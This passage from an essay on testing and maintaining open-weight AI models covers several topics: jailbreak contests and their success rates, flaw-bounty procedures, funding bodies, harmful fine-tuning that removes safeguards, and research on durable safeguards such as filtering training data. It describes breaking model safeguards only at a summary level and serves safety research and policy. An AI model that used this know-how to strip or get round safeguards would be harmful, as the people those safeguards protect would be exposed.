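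Gray Swan runs such contests regularly, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes. The latest, from 16 to 27 November 2026, drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke through a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. As with the kernel's vulnerability reporters, all the successes came from a minority, the 1,179 participants (about 26%) who broke through an average of 133 times each.

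Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of the ranked models to break, at 11.4% of attempts, and OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%. If attempts were independent, ten tries would break Nemotron about 70% of the time and GPT-6.1 Terra about 3% of the time. Nemotron is only one open-weight model, but *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also fared worst in the tracker's tests of AI agents. Gray Swan gains customers when models look breakable, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan uses the contestants' attacks to build private benchmarks, which keeps the answers out of models' training data but prevents other people from checking or reusing the benchmarks.

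In December, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, started a similar service. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Four of its five components are evaluations that were already public, so the index depends on other researchers' work.

A contest in 2024 came closest to the way open-source projects handle bug reports. At DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, the fully open model from Ai2. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2025) describes the procedure. Participants submitted evidence of flaws, a panel from OLMo's safety programme triaged the reports, and participants received cash if their reports showed that the public needed to know more about the model. The panel decided whether to change OLMo's documentation, but it did not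 offer a corrected model. A quick response to a model flaw will probably look like this, since a new warning takes an afternoon and a new training run may take months.

Outside such events, people who find a flaw have few places to report it. Casper and colleagues write that many open-weight developers welcome research and take part in flaw bounties, but that some major ones don't consistently offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to act against people who test in good faith. A few even use licence terms or technical barriers to hinder testing. Curl's maintainers can say how many reports they received in a given week and how many were valid. No developer of a leading open-weight model seems to publish comparable numbers, so it is unclear whether triage is a bottleneck there, as it is for curl, or whether hardly any reports arrive.

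### ROOST and the search for a fund

The nearest counterpart to the Core Infrastructure Initiative is probably ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It began with more than $27 million for its first four years, from philanthropic foundations and companies including OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. This comes to about $6.8 million a year, nearly four times the initiative's annual funding. ROOST builds and maintains free safety software, such as tools for finding child abuse images and reviewing harmful posts, so that small platforms don't have to write their own.

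In October 2025 OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that check whether text breaks a written policy. Anyone can change the policy without retraining the models, and ROOST set up a community where users share what works. This is a sensible way to involve volunteers, who can improve a policy even if they can't repair a model's weights. But like other filters, these classifiers help only if deployers choose to use them. ROOST doesn't fund anyone to find or fix flaws in Kimi K3.

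Other funders pay for testing, but not specifically for open-weight models. Canary, a joint project of the research institute RAND and METR, evaluates advanced models for dangerous capabilities before release. RAND's *Canary* names the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at TED, as its main funder, and METR put the total at $38 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in 2023 for independent research. Like the Core Infrastructure Initiative, the fund pools money from competitors, though the Forum's founders mostly sell closed models.

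No fund seems to pay people to maintain open-weight models after release. The obvious reason is that only the developer's own employees could revise a release, so there is no independent maintainer to pay. The companies that profit from running these models can also free-ride, as OpenSSL's users did, and no failure as public as Heartbleed has yet pushed them to act.

### The missing tools

A shortage of methods would also limit what more money could achieve. Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, most of which involve tasks that software developers have had working tools for for decades.

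Making safeguards last is the hardest part of this work. Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack the same models, the best resist for several hundred training steps. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make it expensive. Even thousands of steps may currently take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

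There is also no agreed way to measure how well a model resists modification. Two recent toolkits test models under a range of modifications, but neither covers everything an attacker might do, and results depend heavily on the tester's settings. So a developer who reports that a model passed has shown less than OpenSSL's developers do when they publish their test coverage.

The number of models makes this worse. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Gray Swan's tracker, which aims to cover every important release, has 78 model reports, many of them on closed models. Most of the 200,000 have almost no users, so testing them all would be wasted effort. But testers need to know which ones matter, and Casper and colleagues found no practical way to trace at scale which models derive from which. Current methods would need millions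 of comparisons to map Hugging Face, and they can't handle models made by merging two others. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model, often disappear after ordinary changes such as compression.

If someone found a serious flaw in a popular open-weight model today, nobody could reliably list the models that had inherited it. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so programs that have one can be checked for a flawed component.

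Casper and colleagues say private companies have not built these tools because the incentives are limited, the research may fail, and even the best result would be a safeguard that only partly works. They call the science of managing these risks a collective good that will take collective effort. Their author list gives some idea of who does this work now. None of the 22 is an unaffiliated volunteer. Eleven work at universities, four at the UK AI Security Institute and two at companies, and the other five belong to non-profit groups or fellowship programmes.

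### What small groups have achieved

The case for outsiders is much stronger in research than in routine testing. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, identifies more than 250 publications that used open language models in ways that required access to the weights. It compares these with more than 130 that used closed models to determine which kinds of study are possible only or mainly with open weights. Not all of this is safety research, but open weights have mattered a great deal there too.

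Some safety work on open-weight models began with volunteers. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord that wanted to train an open language model, and it became a non-profit institute in 2023. Its members wrote a free program for running standard tests on language models, which Hugging Face later used for its public leaderboard. The program is perhaps the best example of volunteer work on checking models. Thousands of people could use it without permission, and because it was open source, outsiders could correct it.

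EleutherAI also helped produce what may be the most promising result on durable safeguards. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues there and at the UK AI Security Institute filtered text related to biological threats out of the data before training small models on it. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Other methods hold up for several hundred steps, though the comparison is a little unfair because O'Brien's figure comes from his own team's tests. The method also removed many harmless documents, and the models could still answer questions when given a relevant text. Casper and colleagues, O'Brien among them, add that one attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss didn't work. Even so, a small institute with public support had made progress on a problem that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI did not mention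 working on in the reports on their most popular models.

Andy Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity while working in MATS, a mentoring programme that pays newcomers a stipend for a few months of research.

As with Schneier's cryptographers, researchers who invent a new attack or method get a paper and perhaps a job. They get very little reward for running the same tests on each new model, and government institutes and companies did that work for the 2026 releases. Miller and colleagues counted publications, but nobody has worked out how many of the people who produced them had no salary or grant for the work.
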